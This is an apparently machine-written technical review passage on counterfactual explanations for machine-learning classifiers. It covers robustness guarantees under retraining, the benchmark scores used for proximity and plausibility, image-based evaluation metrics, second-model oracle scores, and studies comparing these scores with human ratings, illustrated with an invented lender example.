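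By the same reasoning, $D_1$ and $D_2$ can differ by at most $s$, so similar applicants always have similar recourse distances. Auditors can therefore treat the exact distance as a stable measurement, even though the applicants' nearest counterfactuals, and so the advice they get, may be far apart. An inexact search does not guarantee this stability, because it can overshoot the exact distance by different amounts for the two applicants.

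### Guarantees under retraining

Lenders also retrain their models, which can move the boundary past a counterfactual while the applicant is still working towards it. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) addresses this with Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of values. The method looks for counterfactuals whose probability of the desired decision is high on average, at least $1 - \delta$, and varies little across the distribution of weights. Such a counterfactual should lie well inside the approved region. Other terms in the search keep it realistic and close to the factual, as measured with a variational autoencoder.

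Retraining changes the distribution of weights from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(p_2 \| p_1)$, measures how much the two differ and is zero if they are identical. Duell and Fan prove that the new probability of the desired decision is at least

$$(1 - \delta) - 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p_2 \| p_1)}$$

A counterfactual that starts with a probability of at least 95% is therefore sure to stay above 50% if the divergence is below about 0.101. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, a standard argument tightens the bound by removing the factor of 2, which raises the permitted divergence to 0.405.

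Both limits allow very little change because the divergence adds up over all the weights, and the network for the breast cancer data has about 4,100. If every weight's average shifted equally and nothing else changed, the limit of 0.101 would let each average move by only about 0.7% of the weight's standard deviation.

The experiments stayed well within this limit. In the main experiment, Duell and Fan trained the network on 95% of the training data, then added the rest 1% at a time, each time updating only the final layer with a very small learning rate. The divergence never exceeded 0.0005, and the counterfactual's probability stayed above 99.7%, compared with guaranteed minimums of about 97% to 98%. This confirms the theorem for tiny updates. A bank that retrained its whole model on a year of new data would probably get no useful guarantee from it.

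The bank also can't know the divergence until it has retrained the model. To promise anything in advance, it would have to commit to small updates, or to approving anyone who had followed its earlier advice.

The guarantee applies only to counterfactuals that reach the required probability, and the search does not always find one. On the breast cancer data, 13% of its counterfactuals did not even change the decision, compared with less than 1% for the method of Wachter and colleagues. Discarding the failed counterfactuals would leave the people they were meant for without an explanation.

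Duell and Fan do not report how far their counterfactuals are from the factuals, so it is unclear how much distance their method adds. Their robustness score does not show this either, because it divides the counterfactual's movement by its distance from the factual. A more distant counterfactual can therefore get a better score.

For the invented lender that reports probabilities, approval requires a probability of 50%, or 32 points, while a probability of 95% requires almost 35 points. The applicant, who has 24, would need about £21,900 more in savings to reach 95%, which is 37% more than the £16,000 needed for approval. The extra distance depends on how quickly the probability rises near the boundary, which can vary between groups. A lender may reasonably send applicants the safer counterfactual. But an auditor who measures burden with it would count the safety margin as distance from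 approval, and could find a gap between groups that the nearest counterfactuals do not show.

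## Do the usual quality scores measure quality?

Anyone choosing a search method will probably look at a benchmark, which runs many methods on the same data and scores their counterfactuals. The scores take little computation and cover far more cases than a solver or a group of users could check. But each score measures only one property, and a method can score very well for reasons that have little to do with good explanations.

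### What a benchmark table reports

Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods in the CEL library, one of the more careful benchmarks. Every method gets the same training data, models and preprocessing, and five-fold cross-validation repeats each test on different splits of the data. The main scores are for validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Proximity here is the Euclidean distance, combined with a count of changed categories if the data are mixed. Plausibility is how densely real cases occur around the counterfactual, according to a model of the data.

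CEL does not report overshoot. Of the methods that explain one case at a time, CADEX, which adapts an adversarial attack, produced the counterfactuals closest to the factuals, but readers cannot tell whether these were 1% or 300% farther away than necessary. The benchmark could partly fill this gap because half of its classifiers are logistic regressions, for which the exact minimum distance is quick to compute wherever all the features are numerical.

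Some of the averages being compared also cover different people. T-CREx, which makes recommendations for subgroups, produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals than the competing method GLANCE, but it succeeded so rarely that its averages may mostly reflect easy cases.

### Scoring a method on what it optimises

CEL measures plausibility with a normalising flow, a network that converts the data into a simple bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps, so that the density of any case can be calculated. One of the 14 methods, PPCEF, also uses a flow to search for dense regions. Furman and colleagues chose the benchmark's type of flow because the study that introduced PPCEF had found it superior, and two of them had worked on that study. PPCEF received one of the highest plausibility scores.

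PPCEF's counterfactuals may still be realistic. CCHVAE, which uses an autoencoder instead of a flow, also scored highly. But if flows tend to assign too high a density to some odd region of the feature space, PPCEF may place counterfactuals there and score well for it. A fairer test would use a different type of density model, one that none of the methods had used in its search.

In other cases, a perfect score follows from how the method works. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) measures plausibility as the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real case. The FACE method picks its counterfactuals from the training data, so it was bound to score zero, the best possible value, and it did on all seven datasets for which it has results.

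Mothilal and colleagues took more care over this when they tested DiCE. Its search rewards sets of counterfactuals that differ from one another, using the determinant of a similarity matrix, but they deliberately evaluated it with another formula, the average distance between pairs. On one loan dataset, DiCE still scored up to 11 times as high as two simpler searches they had set up for comparison, neither of which rewards variety. DiCE's counterfactuals were also farther from the factual. The two formulas measure much the same property, so the result confirms that the search works as intended, but not that people are better off with more varied counterfactuals.

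*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes this as a general pattern. Designers build certain criteria into a method and then show that it outperforms older methods on selected criteria, although many of the available criteria conflict. The paper recommends running several methods and discarding any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For the original invented lender, we can compare the three counterfactuals by the number of changed features and both distance functions. C, which raises income and closes a loan, is worse on all three criteria than A, which only raises income. A and B, which raises savings, both remain because each is better under one of the distance functions. To choose between them, the paper suggests taking the one nearest to an imaginary ideal with the best value on every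 criterion, which requires another distance function, this time between scores.

### The dispute over distance scores

Sokol and colleagues object to distance scores more fundamentally. A realistic distance function would have to suit each application, but nobody knows how to construct one, so researchers use generic formulas. The results can be highly misleading when a benchmark scores counterfactuals with the same flawed distance that the method used to find them. A method with a distance function tailored to the data is bound to score badly on such a benchmark.

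For the original invented lender, a method that minimises the range-normalised distance returns B, and one that minimises the MAD-weighted distance returns A. Each method scores better in a benchmark that uses its own distance, although each solved its own minimisation problem exactly.

Furman and colleagues would reply that a common protocol at least makes comparison fair, and it does for one purpose. If all the methods are tested on the same people, with the same model, distance function and constraints, and all of them succeed, any difference in average distance is a difference in average overshoot. An auditor who has settled on a distance function can therefore use the proximity column to choose a search method, but not to decide whether that distance reflects effort.

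Distance scores can expose problems that other scores miss. Sokol and colleagues tested their own method, which looks for counterfactuals the model is certain about and ignores distance. On breast cancer data, the model gave this method's counterfactuals an average probability of 97% for the desired class, compared with 95% for DiCE's. But their average MAD-weighted distance from the factual was 782, compared with 2.4 for DiCE's. Either the counterfactuals were absurd, or a feature that hardly varies in the data dominated the distance. Finding out which would require looking at the feature values.

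### Tiny changes with top scores

The conflict between closeness and realism is easy to see in images. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) examined whether the usual scores agree with visual judgements of realism. It compared a gradient search based on that of Wachter and colleagues, a search guided by prototypes, and a generative method that produces whole new images. The generative method's changes looked the most realistic to a human eye, while the gradient search often made faint, scattered changes that resembled adversarial attacks.

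They used three datasets of increasing complexity. In FakeMNIST, the label depends only on a few coloured pixels in the top left corner of a picture of a digit, and the digit itself is irrelevant. The other two were ordinary handwritten digits and photographs of faces, where the model had to recognise makeup. They calculated these scores:

- **Pixel distance** is the L1 distance plus the Euclidean distance.
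- **IM1** uses two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class. It divides the first one's error in reconstructing the counterfactual by the second one's error.
- **IM2** compares the reconstruction by the target-class autoencoder with that by an autoencoder trained on all the classes.
- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) runs the test images and the counterfactuals through a network and compares the averages and covariances of the results.

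Lower is better for all four. In each cell below, the gradient search comes first and the generative method second:

| Score | FakeMNIST | Handwritten digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 11.6 and 6.8 | 16.1 and 99.2 | 147 and 684 |
| IM1 | 1.22 and 0.68 | 0.99 and 0.88 | 0.98 and 1.03 |
| IM2 (× 100) | 0.49 and 0.21 | 0.55 and 0.17 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| FID | 252.5 and 0.1 | 50.2 and 90.7 | 205.6 and 98.4 |

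On FakeMNIST, the generative method does better on every score. On the digits, the gradient search does better on pixel distance and FID. On the faces, FID again ranks the methods correctly, but the gradient search does better on pixel distance and, by a very small margin, on both autoencoder scores.

A tiny change can get a good score without being realistic. Such a change adds almost nothing to either autoencoder's error, so IM1 stays close to its value for the original photograph. FID compares whole sets of images, so a method that returned the test images unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. An almost completely black image got a better IM2 score than a recognisable eight, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct.

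Scores from different papers may not be comparable. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixels from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retrained the autoencoders, the generative method's IM2 on the same digits rose from 0.17 to 1.47. A reader who compared that 1.47 with the prototype search's 0.53, which was measured on the first scale, would wrongly conclude that the prototype search was better.

Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the generative method explained a different kind of network from the other two, so some of the differences in their comparison may come from the networks. A score's usefulness also depends on its purpose. Pixel distance correctly identified the smaller change, and if that change alters the model's decision, it is a genuine counterfactual. It is a poor explanation for a person who cannot see any difference between the two images, but an auditor who wants to know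 the distance to the boundary should look for it.

### Asking a second model

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two replacements that rely on other classifiers. They assumed that a tiny adversarial change exploits peculiarities of one model, so a separately trained model should be less likely to respond to it.

Their Label Variation Score is for data with several labels per image, such as makeup, lipstick and smiling. For each label $k$, they train a separate classifier $g_k$ and average how much its prediction changes between each of the $n$ test images, $x_i$, and its counterfactual, $x_i'$:

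$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\big(g_k(x_i),\; g_k(x_i')\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two predictions are and is zero if they are identical. A good counterfactual for makeup should produce a high score for makeup and perhaps lipstick, but a low one for smiling. On FakeMNIST, the generative method had a high score for the coloured pixels and zero for the digits, while the two other searches also changed the digits. The score needs data with many labels and cannot detect changes in anything unlabelled, and a person must decide which labels should change.

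The simpler oracle score is the share of valid counterfactuals that a second classifier puts in the same class as the first classifier does. On the faces, it was 90% for the generative method, 83% for the gradient search and 33% for the prototype search.

The oracle score depends on the second model. After retraining, the same digit counterfactuals from the gradient search scored 73% with one pixel scale and 48% with the other. The three methods ranked in the same order with both scales, and also when Hvilshøj and colleagues trained the second model from ten different starting points.

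Liedeker and colleagues use a version that multiplies the probabilities two models give to the desired class. This can rank a counterfactual that only one model assigns to that class above one that both do. If both models give a probability of 60%, the score is 0.36. If one gives 95% and the other 40%, the score is 0.38, although the second model doesn't assign the counterfactual to the desired class.

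A more serious problem is that a second model can reject a counterfactual that is true of the first. Suppose someone trains a second model on the original invented lender's records, and it requires 33 points instead of 32. It rejects counterfactual B, which has exactly 32 points, but approves the applicant with another £2,000 in savings, which overshoots the exact answer by 0.005. The oracle score therefore favours searches that overshoot over searches that find the exact nearest counterfactual. If the second model's boundary is equally likely to lie on either side of the first one's, about half of all exact nearest counterfactuals will fail the test.

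Checking counterfactuals against a second model also penalises methods for finding the first model's peculiarities. The lender with the subsidised scheme does approve some people with low incomes. A second model that had not learned about the scheme would reject the nearest counterfactual, even though that counterfactual is correct and an auditor would want to know about it. Disagreement between the models is a reason to examine the case more closely, but the lender's own model still determines whether the counterfactual is valid.

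Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* by training the second model to imitate the first instead of learning from the original labels. The copy should then reproduce the broad shape of the boundary but not every small irregularity. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the copy's decision.

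### Tests with known answers

Bender and colleagues also planted a fault in a model so that they would know what a good explanation should reveal. They added a copyright tag to face photographs in such a way that it went together with smiling, and the model learned to rely on the tag. They then gave each method's counterfactuals to a simulated user who knew the truth and used them to correct the training data. After retraining, they measured the share of the model's errors that had disappeared, on photographs where the tag no longer went with smiling:

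| Method | Decision changed | Copy's decision also changed | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial Visual Counterfactual Explanations | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE (their own method) | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

DiME changed the decision in most cases, but its counterfactuals were almost useless for repairing the model. The non-adversarial rate predicted how the methods ranked at repair much better than validity did. But SCE had an advantage on the non-adversarial rate because its search follows the gradients of another copy of the model. The repair test is more independent of how the methods work, though a real user would not know the truth in advance.

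In a second dataset, called Square, each image contains a small square on a plain background. The images vary only in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends on the square, but the background usually matches it and covers more of the image, so the model learned to use the background. Bender and colleagues measured how often the counterfactuals changed the background more than the square, and divided this by how often the background was the dominant feature. The ratio was 0% for DiME and 104% for SCE. The ideal is 100%, so the paper's rule that higher is better doesn't hold above that.

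A test like this has to check what the model has learned as well as how the data were made. In FakeMNIST, the digits carry no information about the label, but a network may still react to them by accident. If altering a digit changes the network's decision, the counterfactual shows a flaw in the network, but the Label Variation Score counts it against the search method.

These tests also check which features change, not whether a closer counterfactual exists. To check that, researchers still need an exact minimum to compare with.

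### Predicting the decisions nearby

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether DiCE's counterfactuals help a person guess how the classifier treats similar cases. They replaced the person with a simple model that gives each new case the decision of the closest example, choosing only from the factual and up to ten counterfactuals. They drew 1,000 random cases from each of three spheres around the factual, with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 MADs, and compared the simple model's guesses with the classifier's decisions.

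It did about as well as LIME, an explanation method that fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the factual, and in most settings it was better at identifying the cases with the desired decision. This is impressive for so few examples, and the comparison tests something users might want to do.

As a test of distance, though, it can rank a farther counterfactual above the nearest one. With one counterfactual, the simple model puts the boundary halfway between it and the original example. Suppose the applicant to the original invented lender has £4,000 in savings and needs £20,000, and only her savings can vary. Given the exact nearest counterfactual, the simple model predicts approval from £12,000 upwards, which is wrong for everyone between £12,000 and £20,000. If the counterfactual is £36,000 instead, which is twice as far away as necessary, the halfway point is £20,000, so every prediction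 is right and the counterfactual gets a perfect score.

Someone who knew that the counterfactual was the nearest one would not make this mistake, because they would put the boundary at the counterfactual. The test measures what people could infer if nobody told them it was the nearest.

### Comparing the scores with people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues asked whether seven common scores agree with what people think of counterfactuals. They chose 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, all from one prototype-guided search, so that the sample covered the range of scores. The seven scores were:

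- the number of features changed
- the distance from the factual
- the distance to real cases
- how independent the changed features were of one another
- the two-model oracle score
- the trust score, which compares the distances to the predicted class and the nearest other class
- how many of the model's most important features had changed

Each of the 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals, shown in a table beside the original case with the changes highlighted. They rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into a combined quality score.

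Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the combined rating, at 0.307, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The other six scores all had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

The individual datasets gave conflicting results. For mushrooms, several scores, including distance and the number of changes, correlated negatively with some ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, people seemed to prefer fuller explanations. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Seven scores, six ratings and three datasets make 126 correlations, so about six would be significant by chance.

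The direction of these correlations is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the researchers used the raw numbers, a positive correlation would mean that a higher trust score went with worse ratings.

Combining the scores did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model. On average, each kind predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals worse than guessing the mean rating. In the best example they give, a random forest used three scores to explain 33% of the variation in satisfaction ratings on the heart disease data. However, the best of so many attempts will look good partly by luck.

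The study was too small to rule out modest relationships. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. Even for the full sample, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. The average ratings of different counterfactuals were also similar, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale, so there was little variation for any score to predict. Still, the results do not support the common practice of substituting these scores for human opinion.

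### What people can and cannot judge

A larger study, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), examined which qualities go with satisfaction. It used CounterEval, a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactual scenarios on overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, fairness, complexity and understandability. After excluding ten people, mostly for signs of careless answers, the researchers predicted satisfaction from the other seven ratings.

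A linear model based on the other ratings explained about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction, and almost as much in scenarios not used to fit it. Feasibility and trust mattered most. One extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction when the other ratings were held constant. The model still explained 58% of the variation without those two ratings.

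This success is compatible with the failure of the computed scores, because here ratings predict other ratings by the same person. Someone who likes an explanation may well rate it higher on everything, and most of the seven ratings were indeed correlated. The researchers had also edited some scenarios to cover a wider range of quality, which makes strong relationships easier to find. In practice, a lender who wants satisfied applicants should first make sure that its advice is feasible.

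In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week, and the advice is to get a bachelor's degree in order to earn an above-average salary. Participants can tell whether they understand this advice and whether it is realistic for her. But they haven't been shown the cases they would need to judge whether the model would also have changed its prediction if she had worked 25 hours a week.

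Domnich and colleagues define trust as the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome, but participants could not run the model to check this. They could therefore give a high rating to an invalid counterfactual that sounded sensible, or a low rating to a valid one that exposed a strange rule.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports a related pattern in a survey of 148 people about explanations of animal photographs. The explanations respondents preferred were linked to the features they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. Their choices may therefore reflect how people recognise animals more than how the network does.

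The paper warns against simple satisfaction questionnaires. One alternative is to have people perform a task. Domnich and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict a system's decisions but did not reliably increase their trust in it. A similar experiment could test whether overshoot matters to users. One group would see the exact nearest counterfactuals from a model with a known boundary, another would see counterfactuals three times as far away, and both would then predict the model's decisions on new cases.
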